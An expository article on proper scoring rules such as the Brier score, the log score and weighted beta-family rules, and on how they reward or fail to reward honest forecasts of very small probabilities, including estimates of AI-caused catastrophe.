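# Scoring rules and question formats for very small probabilities of catastrophe

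## What is a scoring rule, and why are tiny probabilities hard to check?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once people know what happened. Meteorologists developed it to grade rain forecasts, and economists, psychologists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments now use it to compare forecasters and to give them a reason to report what they really think. Most of the forecasts graded this way are for events of moderate probability, such as rain tomorrow or a home win. For a catastrophe, an honest answer may be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and with probabilities that small, a good forecast and a bad one can earn almost the same grade for a very long time.

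Suppose two people estimate the probability that an AI system causes a disaster that kills 100,000 people this year. The pessimist says 1 in 100 and the optimist says 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number killed, is 1,000 by the pessimist's estimate and 1 by the optimist's. A safeguard that halves the risk would save an expected 500 lives this year by the first estimate and half a life by the second, so a regulator deciding whether to pay for it needs to know which estimate to use.

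Suppose the year passes without a disaster. The pessimist had given that outcome a probability of 99% and the optimist 99.999%, so the evidence favours the optimist by a factor of about 1.01. An observer who trusted the two equally at the start of the year should end it with 50.25% on the optimist. A disaster would have favoured the pessimist by a factor of 1,000, but both experts think a disaster very unlikely, so neither expects to see the evidence that could settle their dispute.

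Gaps this large do occur. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people selected for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments), put it at 0.12%, lower by a factor of more than 160.

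### Why the obvious rule fails

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no event is a number between 0 and 1. Here, *p* is the probability the forecaster believes, *q* is the probability they report, and *y* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule turns *q* and *y* into a grade.

The most natural rule gives a forecaster points equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, applies it to a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. The forecaster earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 points by reporting these beliefs honestly, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun.

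A die makes the trouble with unlikely events plainer. The question is whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who reports the honest 1/6 can expect 1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 5/6, or about 0.72 points. One who declares a six impossible collects a full point on every throw that is not a six, which averages 0.83. In general the expected points are

(1 − *p*) − (1 − 2*p*)*q*

and this is a straight line in *q* that slopes downwards whenever *p* is below one half. The best report for any event less likely than not is therefore zero. Under this rule the pessimist and the optimist would hand in the same forecast, and the thousandfold difference between their beliefs would vanish from the record.

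Other scoring rules have the same fault. An exercise in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) uses the absolute loss, which is the distance between report and outcome, and the best report is again 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the version for continuous quantities also fails, "despite its intuitive appeal", because it encourages forecasters to overstate whatever they already think most likely.

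A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The word "strictly" matters. A rule that awards zero points whatever happens is proper, since honesty does as well under it as anything else, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest. (Usage varies. Neyman keeps the word "proper" for rules that are strictly proper in the sense used here.)

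### The Brier score and the log score

Two strictly proper rules dominate practice. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (*q* − *y*)²

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better:

log score = ln *q* if the event happens, ln(1 − *q*) if it does not

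A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The log scores are −0.36 and −1.20. Signs and scales differ between authors. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that higher is better under some conventions and lower is better under others. The original Brier score ran from 0 to 2 because it added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it is twice the yes-or-no version used here.

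The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects the score

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on the report *q*, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected score.

The calculation also shows that if *p* is the true probability, reporting *q* scores worse than reporting *p* by (*q* − *p*)² on average. This difference is the expected excess loss.

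Under the log score, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* has an expected score of *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope of this expected score in *q* is (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above *p*. The expected score therefore peaks only at *q* = *p*.

These rules solve a problem that Brier (1950) described in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He was writing for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could raise their scores by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wrote that a forecaster who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself" under the squared score.

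Propriety ensures only that forecasters get the best expected score, calculated from their own probabilities, by reporting what they believe, even if that belief is badly mistaken. The proof also assumes that forecasters want the best expected score, which isn't the goal of a contestant trying to win a single first prize.

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, as MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an elementary introduction built around a football prediction contest. All of them give the best expected score to the true probabilities, but they can rank other forecasts differently. In MacKay's example, Brazil beat Ghana. One contestant had given win, draw and loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another had given them 55%, 45% and 0%. The second contestant gets the better log score, because that score depends only on the probability given to what happened. The first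 gets the better Brier score, because their remaining probability was more evenly spread. With only two possible outcomes, both scores favour whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. Even so, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Anyone who wants to grade forecasts of catastrophe therefore has to choose a rule, and the two standard scores differ most clearly near zero. If a disaster happens that the forecaster had all but ruled out, the log score sets no limit on the penalty, while the Brier score limits it to 1.

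After one year without a catastrophe, the two forecasts score almost the same. The pessimist gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the optimist gets 0.0000000001. Their log scores are −0.01005 and −0.00001. The optimist does slightly better under both rules, and would do better by the same margin after such a year even if the pessimist were right about the risk.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single score combines calibration and discrimination, though a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events given a 1% probability should happen about 1% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

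Brier's paper includes an example with real forecasts for 10 occasions, 3 of which had rain. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart could do no better than to say 30% every time. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts varied with the weather and scored 0.19.

MacKay sets out the standard way to split the average Brier score over many forecasts:

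average Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of events that happened, and forecasters cannot change it. The other two terms require grouping events that received the same forecast. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed frequency. It measures miscalibration, so a large value is bad. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency *f*, and it measures discrimination.

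Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible accidents occur. A forecaster who gives each accident a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and their average Brier score is 0.0099. A far better forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 accidents, including all 10 that occur, and zero to the rest. Their average score is 0.0090, an improvement of only 0.0009.

Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that follow, so the optimist's "1 in 100,000" is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated by itself. To judge its calibration, we would need a series of similar forecasts long enough for some of the events to have happened.

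### Repeatable rates and one-off events

Such a run exists only for some kinds of small probability. Some are repeatable rates. If a language model gives a dangerous answer to 3 requests in every million, each new request is another trial, and a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce about 3,000 dangerous answers daily, which one can count, at least in principle. Other small probabilities are for one-off events, of which human extinction by 2100 is the extreme case. There will be only one outcome, and there is no count of past cases to compare with the forecast.

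Engineers mostly ask for rates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants any failure of an airliner's systems that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, this means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The average is the number of occurrences predicted over the operating life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours flown. British nuclear regulators also use rates. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

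AI developers have largely avoided such figures. According to the same survey of open problems, they tend to rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no provider that stated its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

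The numbers for AI catastrophe come instead from forecasters, and increasingly from AI systems themselves. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading language models estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median answers for a catastrophe caused by AI as 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts answered a similar question that spring in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1%, about twelve times as much, if it is rapid. All of these forecasts are about one-off events.

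A scoring rule can grade forecasts of both repeatable and one-off events. The proof of propriety holds for both because it uses only the forecaster's belief and a single outcome. A forecaster who will certainly receive the score therefore has the same reason to be honest about an election as about a die. Repetition lets other people check the forecast, since with enough trials they can compare a claimed rate of 3 in a million with the observed count. A one-off event leaves only a single 0 or 1, so the usual remedy is to judge the forecaster on a collection of other questions and hope that skill on those carries over. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check because nobody would be left to award the score if extinction happened.

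The distinction between the two is blurry in practice. The FAA's target is a rate, but hardly anyone could verify it by counting failures. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 75 million hours, in which a failure exactly at the limit would occur 0.075 times on average. Engineers therefore calculate the figure, largely by working out how several separate failures could combine, and the FAA warns in its guidance that a calculation alone is generally not enough.

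Annual risks can look like repeated trials even when the risk changes from year to year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, which would mean about one epidemic every 330 years if the risk stayed constant. The median rose to 1.5% if language models reach certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. If the experts are right about that increase, many years without such an epidemic before models reach those abilities are weak evidence about the risk in the first year afterward.

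## How do the Brier and logarithmic scores treat errors near zero?

An honest report gets the best expected result under both scores, but the scores differ in how much expected loss they add for reporting something else. For a true probability *p* and a report *q*, the Brier score adds (*q* − *p*)², as proved above. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, a commentary for medical researchers, points out that this excess depends on the size of the error and not on the true probability. Overstating a patient's risk by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected loss whether the real risk is 5% or 50%. When both *p* and *q* are near zero, their difference is small even if one is many times the other. Reporting one in a billion when the true probability is one in a thousand, or the reverse, adds less than one in a million to the expected loss.

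The log score works differently, and the calculation is easier with log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. The expected excess log loss is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The first term comes from the times when the event happens and the second from the times when it does not. When *p* and *q* are both small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the second term is about *q* − *p*. Now let *r* = *q*/*p*, so that *r* is 10 for a report ten times too high and 0.1 for one ten times too low. The first term becomes −*p* ln *r*, the second becomes about *p*(*r* − 1), and together they come to about

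*p*(*r* − 1 − ln *r*)

The Brier excess therefore depends on the difference between the reported and true probabilities, while the log excess is *p* times a function of their ratio.

For small errors the two formulas are closely related. When *r* is near 1, *r* − 1 − ln *r* is close to (*r* − 1)²/2, which makes the excess log loss about (*q* − *p*)²/(2*p*). That is the Brier excess divided by 2*p*. At a true probability of 1 in 10,000 the division multiplies the cost of a small error by 5,000, whereas at one half the exact multiplier is only 2. (A weight function, which shows how strongly a proper rule punishes errors at each level of probability, extends this comparison to every proper rule.)

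### What a wrong answer costs when the truth is 1 in 10,000

To express these losses in money, suppose a forecaster puts up $1,000 and forfeits $1,000 times the Brier score, so they can lose at most $1,000. The log score has no maximum loss, so its scale must be set another way. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, matches the rules at two points: a report that is certain and correct, and a report that spreads the probability evenly. A report of 50% forfeits $250 under the Brier score, so the matching log rule charges $250 each time the probability given to the actual outcome halves, or about $361 times the log loss. Each halving is one bit of information, and the LessWrong post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains that the multiplier in such a payment is the price paid for information, here $250 a bit.

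The table shows what three wrong reports cost on average, compared with an honest 1 in 10,000.

| Report | Excess Brier score | In money | Excess log loss | In money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (ten times too high) | 0.00000081 | 0.08 cents | 0.00067 | 24 cents |
| 1 in 100,000 (ten times too low) | 0.0000000081 | 0.0008 cents | 0.00014 | 5 cents |
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.001 cents | infinite | no limit |

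Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 and has $1,000 at stake expects to gain only a thousandth of a cent by reporting that belief instead of zero. The rule is strictly proper, so the honest report is the best one, but the gain is too small to motivate even a minute's thought. The stake would have to be $100 million for the honest report to be worth one dollar more than a report of zero.

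Raising the stakes does not solve the problem, because it also magnifies the effect of luck. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.0001, since the event sometimes happens. A tenfold overestimate raises this by 0.8%, and a report of zero raises it by 0.01%. The same forecaster expects a log loss of about 0.001, which a tenfold overestimate raises by 66% and a tenfold underestimate by 14%. These percentages are the same at any stake, and they show more clearly than the dollar figures how much more strongly the log score responds to such errors.

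### Zero beats any report above twice the truth

A report of zero has a Brier excess of *p*², and a report of *q* has an excess of (*q* − *p*)², which is larger whenever *q* is above 2*p*. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, someone who says 1 in 4,000 can expect a worse Brier score than someone who says the event is impossible.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, would stop using the Brier score because it can favour a forecast of zero for an event that is possible. In one example, an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson calls the zero a failure and the other forecast a reasonably good attempt at a very small probability, because people intuitively compare small probabilities by their ratio rather than their difference. Jewson would replace the Brier score with the likelihood,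 which is the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. The logarithm of the likelihood is the total log score.

Jewson also writes that the likelihood favours the non-zero forecast in every sample, but this is true only once the event has happened. A forecast of zero gets a perfect log score until then, and an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 per trial has a 37% chance of not happening in 1,000 trials.

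The same issue arises in earthquake forecasting. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) set the true probability at 0.001 because this is comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in the days before the destructive earthquake there. They find that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002, although its expected log score is minus infinity.

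Neither score gives a forecaster who knows the true probability a reason to report zero. The difference between the scores matters when ranking forecasters who are all wrong to some degree, as will usually be the case for catastrophes. For example, a pessimist might put the yearly risk of an AI disaster at 1 in 100 and an optimist at 1 in 100,000. The expected Brier score favours the forecast with the smaller absolute difference from the true probability, so the optimist does better unless the true risk is above the midpoint, about 1 in 200. If the true risk were 1 in 300, the optimist would have the better expected Brier score despite being wrong by a factor of more than 300, compared with a factor of 3 for the pessimist. The expected log score would favour the pessimist, as it does whenever the true risk is above about 1 in 690.

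Forecasters could score well by dismissing rare events long before the Brier score existed. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, describe the case of John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps who predicted tornadoes in the spring of 1884. Finley made 2,803 yes-or-no predictions and got 2,708 right, or over 96%. Critics soon noticed that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley had real skill, since 28 of his 100 tornado predictions came true, about 15 times as many as chance would have produced.

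For forecasts that are always 0 or 1, the Brier score is the share of wrong answers, so Finley scores worse than someone who always says no (0.034 against 0.018). This is largely due to the yes-or-no format. Suppose Finley had said 28% instead of "tornado" and 0.85% instead of "no tornado", which are the frequencies of tornadoes that followed each prediction. Finley could have known these numbers only in hindsight, but they show how informative the predictions were. With them, Finley's Brier score would have been 0.0153, which beats always saying no and is 14% better than giving the overall frequency of tornadoes every time. The log loss would have been 25% better than that same baseline. The Brier score therefore rewards skill with rare events if forecasters can state probabilities, though less than the log score does.

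### Why a tenfold overestimate costs more on average

Writers on forecasting often say that the log score heavily penalizes overconfidence, because the loss has no upper limit when a forecaster all but rules out an event that then happens. In the table, though, the expected penalty for reporting 1 in 1,000 is almost five times that for reporting 1 in 100,000. This is because the large loss from reporting too low a probability occurs only when the rare event happens, while the small loss from reporting too high a probability occurs whenever it doesn't.

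Imagine 10,000 questions, each about an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and suppose that exactly one of the events happens, which is the average number. With the log rule at $250 a bit, three forecasters who give the same answer every time would forfeit these amounts, to the nearest ten dollars:

| Report | On the 9,999 quiet questions | On the one event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3,610 | $2,490 | $6,100 |
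| 1 in 10,000 (honest) | $360 | $3,320 | $3,680 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $40 | $4,150 | $4,190 |

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 pays slightly more than an accurate forecaster on almost every question. Over 10,000 questions, these charges add up to far more than the $830 saved when the event happens. A forecaster who says 1 in 100,000 saves $320 in total on the questions where nothing happens and pays an extra $830 when the event happens. Each further tenfold cut in the forecast adds another $830 to the cost of the event, with no upper limit. But this cost grows only with the logarithm of the error, while the cost of an overestimate grows roughly in proportion to the error. A forecaster would have to say about 1 in 22 million, an underestimate by a factor of some 2,200, before the average cost matched that of saying 1 in 1,000.

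This can produce rankings that look odd to anyone who thinks in orders of magnitude. If the true yearly risk of the AI disaster is 1 in 1,000, the pessimist's forecast is ten times too high and the optimist's is a hundred times too low, yet the optimist has the better expected log score.

The log score does favour caution when errors are equal by subtraction. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that, of two forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount, the log score gives the better expected result to the one closer to one half, while the Brier score treats them alike. Suppose again that the truth is 1 in 10,000. A report of 0.00001 is too low by 0.00009, and a report of 0.00019 is too high by 0.00009. Their excess log losses are 0.00014 and 0.000026, so the low report's loss is about five times as large. When the errors are equal as ratios, the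 order reverses, because a tenfold overestimate misses by 0.0009, ten times as far as a tenfold underestimate.

Whether the log score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates depends on how the error is measured. On average, it penalizes overestimates more when the two errors are off by the same factor, and underestimates more when they are off by the same amount in absolute terms. Under either measure, the largest single loss always goes to the forecaster who gave the lowest probability to something that then happened.

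### When rare questions share a scoreboard with common ones

Forecasting tournaments and tests of language models usually average a score over many kinds of question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) use an example of 100 questions to show how this averaging affects the measurement of skill with rare events. Half are coin flips, with a base rate of 50%, and half concern rare events, with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who knows only these base rates expects a Brier score of 0.25 on each coin-flip question and 0.0475 on each rare one.

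Suppose a rare-event expert predicts all 50 rare-event questions perfectly, which lowers the Brier score on them from 0.0475 to 0, but does no better than chance on the 50 coin flips. The expert's average over all 100 questions is about 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, which is what a calibrated forecaster would get by saying 82% or 18% each time. This forecaster's average is about 0.1, clearly better than the expert's, because perfect foresight on the rare events lowers the average less than half as much as a moderate edge on the coin flips.

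The log score narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the second forecaster says 82% or 18% each time, the average log losses are about 0.347 for the expert and 0.338 for the second forecaster. For probabilities as small as those of catastrophes, the problem returns under both scores. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, perfect foresight improves the expected Brier score by 0.0001 and the expected log loss by 0.001. The edge on a single coin flip improves the expected Brier score 1,000 times as much and the expected log loss about 200 times as much.

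Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population, because the mix of cases can change the score far more than the quality of the predictions does. If a model predicts the true risk exactly in two groups of patients, and that risk is 10% in one and 20% in the other, its expected Brier scores differ by 0.07. Predicting 20% when the true risk is 10% raises the expected score by only 0.01. For forecasting, this means reporting scores on rare questions in a separate table.

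Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, since each has different weaknesses. They illustrate calibration's weaknesses with a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster's calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the forecasts are plainly more useful. The second forecaster does better on both proper scores, by 14% on the Brier score and 43% on log loss.

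### The dispute over which score to use

The case for the log score goes back at least to Good's *Rational Decisions* (reprinted in 1992), which began as a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. Good suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. Later defenders have added that the log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, a property called locality. Bickel reports that Shuford and colleagues proved in 1966 that no other proper rule has this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the result holds without assuming, as they did, that the rule is differentiable. Without locality, a student who put more probability on the right answer than a classmate can get a lower mark, as happened to a contestant in MacKay's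 football example. Bickel expects students to find that unfair.

This argument is weaker than it seems for catastrophes, because a question such as "Will an AI disaster kill 100,000 people this year?" has only two possible outcomes, and such reversals cannot occur on a single question with two outcomes.

A different argument, which Bickel also notes, does carry over. Only the log score matches how evidence should shift an observer's trust between forecasters. A disaster is 1,000 times as likely under the pessimist's forecast as under the optimist's, so their log scores that year differ by the logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Adding up these differences year by year gives the logarithm of the total evidence for one forecaster over the other. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) likewise favours the log score partly because it translates directly into probabilities and bits of information.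 The Brier score has no such translation. After the disaster, the pessimist's Brier score is 0.980 and the optimist's is 1.000, a gap of only 0.02, although the event should nearly settle their disagreement.

The economist Reinhard Selten instead favored the Brier score, which economists call the quadratic rule. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, derives it from four properties that he considered desirable. One of them, as Bickel explains, is neutrality: the expected loss from reporting *q* when the truth is *p* should equal the loss from reporting *p* when the truth is *q*. If two experts say 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 and one of them is right, the other's expected loss under the Brier score is 0.00000081 in either case. Under the log score, it is 0.0014 if the mistaken expert said 1 in 10,000 and 0.00067 if the mistaken expert said 1 in 1,000.

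A defender of the log score can answer that this imbalance is reasonable. If the truth is 1 in 1,000, the event happens ten times as often as it would otherwise, so the lower report fails ten times as often. Bickel recounts a similar exchange about effectiveness, the property that a report closer to the truth, by some measure of distance, always gets the better expected score. Friedman argued that scoring rules should have this property, and Nau replied that the requirement was difficult to justify. The Brier score has the property and the log score does not, at least when distance is the ordinary difference between two probabilities. Nau's reply has some weight near zero, because the dispute there is over how to measure distance. By the ordinary measure, zero is closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 400 is, and Jewson argues that this is the wrong way to measure.

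Selten also objects that the log score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Suppose two forecasters say one in a million and one in a billion, and the event happens. Their log scores differ by 6.9, as much as the second forecaster in Paleka and colleagues' example gains over 32 coin-flip questions. Few people can probably tell those two probabilities apart by judgment, yet this one question could decide which forecaster looks better. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

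Jewson replies that forecasts of 0 or 1 deserve the worst possible score when they fail, since one can never be completely certain. A forecaster can also avoid an infinite loss by never saying zero, with almost no effect on the score otherwise. Critics can answer that people do make such forecasts in practice. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of written justifications on a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score because forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% were "not uncommon" in its data. The log score would have required adjusting those forecasts, and according to the study, it was difficult to justify one adjustment over another. The usual remedy, a floor on the log score, also weakens the incentive to be honest below the floor. Mistakes in recording outcomes make the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues mention error rates of 1% to 5% when a language model with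 a search tool decides how questions turned out, and one such mistake can lower an excellent rare-event forecaster's score by more than years of good answers raised it.

The Brier and log scores are more likely to rank people differently when more of them give extreme answers. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten members of the public who answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The rankings by Brier score and by log score had a correlation of only 0.15. One person came third by the Brier score and last by the log score because they tended to give extreme forecasts, some of which were wrong. Ten people are too few for a general conclusion, and Bickel found far closer agreement among 1,030 students who took a Stanford exam over five years. Their total marks under the two rules had a rank correlation of 0.991. But the students knew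 that the log rule would decide their marks, which gave them a strong reason to avoid probabilities near zero.

Machete cites the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that any reason for choosing one proper rule over another must come from how real people depart from the ideal. Serafini and colleagues similarly tie the choice to how the forecast will be used. They suggest that the log score may be the right choice if authorities will broadcast an alarm whenever a probability crosses a threshold, because overconfidence may then lead to deaths, while the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. For probabilities of catastrophe this favours the log score, since the Brier score hardly distinguishes 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The log score still does not put safety first, because on average it penalises a forecast that is ten times too high more than one that is ten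 times too low, and its formula does not account for how many people the disaster would kill.

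## Can a scoring rule give more weight to rare disasters and stay honest?

The Brier and log scores are two of infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a designer can build another that punishes underestimates of rare disasters more heavily. Such a rule can put extra weight on errors at low probabilities or on forecasts of very large losses and still reward honesty, but not if it puts the weight on the years in which a disaster happened.

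### A weight for every probability

Suppose a town can buy a safeguard against flooding that costs *t* dollars for every dollar of damage it would prevent. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of a flood is above *t*. The town trusts its forecaster, so it buys whenever the reported probability *q* is above *t*. If it buys and no flood comes, it has wasted *t* dollars. If it doesn't buy and a flood comes, it loses $1 when it could have lost only *t*, so the mistake costs 1 − *t* dollars. Penalizing the forecaster by these amounts gives a proper scoring rule, because an honest report leads the town to the cheaper decision on average. The rule is not strictly proper, because every report on the same side of *t* leads to the same decision.

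Now imagine many towns that face different prices. The weight function, ω(*t*), gives the number of towns at each price. Adding up their mistakes produces a loss with two parts:

- if the event does not happen, the integral of *t* ω(*t*) from 0 to *q*
- if the event happens, the integral of (1 − *t*) ω(*t*) from *q* to 1

This rule is strictly proper as long as no range of prices is empty. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper rule for yes-or-no events has this form. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) interprets the thresholds as the relative costs of false alarms and misses, as this section does.

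If the true probability is *p*, a report of *q* misleads only the towns whose price *t* lies between *p* and *q*, and each of them expects to lose |*t* − *p*|. The expected excess loss is therefore the integral of |*t* − *p*| ω(*t*) between *p* and *q*.

The Brier score has the same weight at every price, so it would suit a world in which 98% of the people who use a forecast face prices between 1 and 99 cents on the dollar. A forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000 misleads 0.09% of the towns, and each of those loses very little. The log score has the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is close to 1/*t* when the price *t* is near zero. It therefore puts about as many towns at prices between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

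The weight function determines which errors matter most, and it can also affect what a model learns. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned two models that predict from tables of data and found that changing the scoring rule used in training changed their results on various scores.

### One scale for the known rules

Near zero, many rules have a weight close to *t*^(−α), where a larger α puts more weight on tiny probabilities. The Brier score has α = 0 and the log score has α = 1. At α = 2 the expected excess loss is

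*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

which is called the Itakura–Saito loss. It mirrors the log score. Leaving aside the factor *p* in the log score's excess, the Itakura–Saito loss charges 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and the log score charges the same two amounts the other way round.

Buja and colleagues derived the rule between them, at α = 1.5, from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers. The rule's loss is √((1 − *q*)/*q*) if the event happens and √(*q*/(1 − *q*)) if it does not.

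For small probabilities, the expected excess loss under the weight *t*^(−α) equals *p*^(2−α) times a function of the ratio of the reported probability to the true one. The table shows what this implies, and its last column covers the pessimist, who puts the yearly risk of an AI disaster at 1 in 100, and the optimist, who puts it at 1 in 100,000.

| α | Rule | Cost of a tenfold underestimate, relative to a tenfold overestimate | Cost of a tenfold error if the event is ten times rarer | The pessimist has the better expected score if the true risk is above |
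|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 0.01 | 100 times smaller | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | log | 0.21 | 10 times smaller | 1 in 690 |
| 1.5 | boosting | 1 | 3.2 times smaller | 1 in 3,200 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 4.8 | the same | 1 in 14,500 |
| 3 | no common name | 100 | 10 times larger | 1 in 50,000 |

The log score therefore penalizes forecasts that are ten times too low less than forecasts that are ten times too high because of its weight function, and a designer can reverse this by choosing a different one. At α = 1.5, the pessimist and the optimist have equal expected scores when the true probability is the geometric mean of their forecasts, as someone who thinks in orders of magnitude would expect.

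### The beta family and Winkler's rules

Buja and colleagues also set out a family of rules with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. Its weight function is

*t*^(*a*−1) (1 − *t*)^(*b*−1)

The beta family gets its name from the beta distribution in statistics, whose formula has the same shape. Setting both numbers to 1 gives the Brier score, 0 gives the log score, and −1/2 gives the boosting rule. Near zero, *a* corresponds to 1 − α.

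When *a* and *b* are positive and differ, the rule puts more weight on one end of the scale. The weight centres on the price *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a user who cares about decisions near 1 in 1,000 could choose *a* = 1 and *b* = 999. About 63% of the weight then falls below 1 in 1,000, compared with 0.1% under the Brier score. With $1,000 at stake, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 gains about half a cent on average by reporting it instead of zero, compared with a thousandth of a cent under the Brier score.

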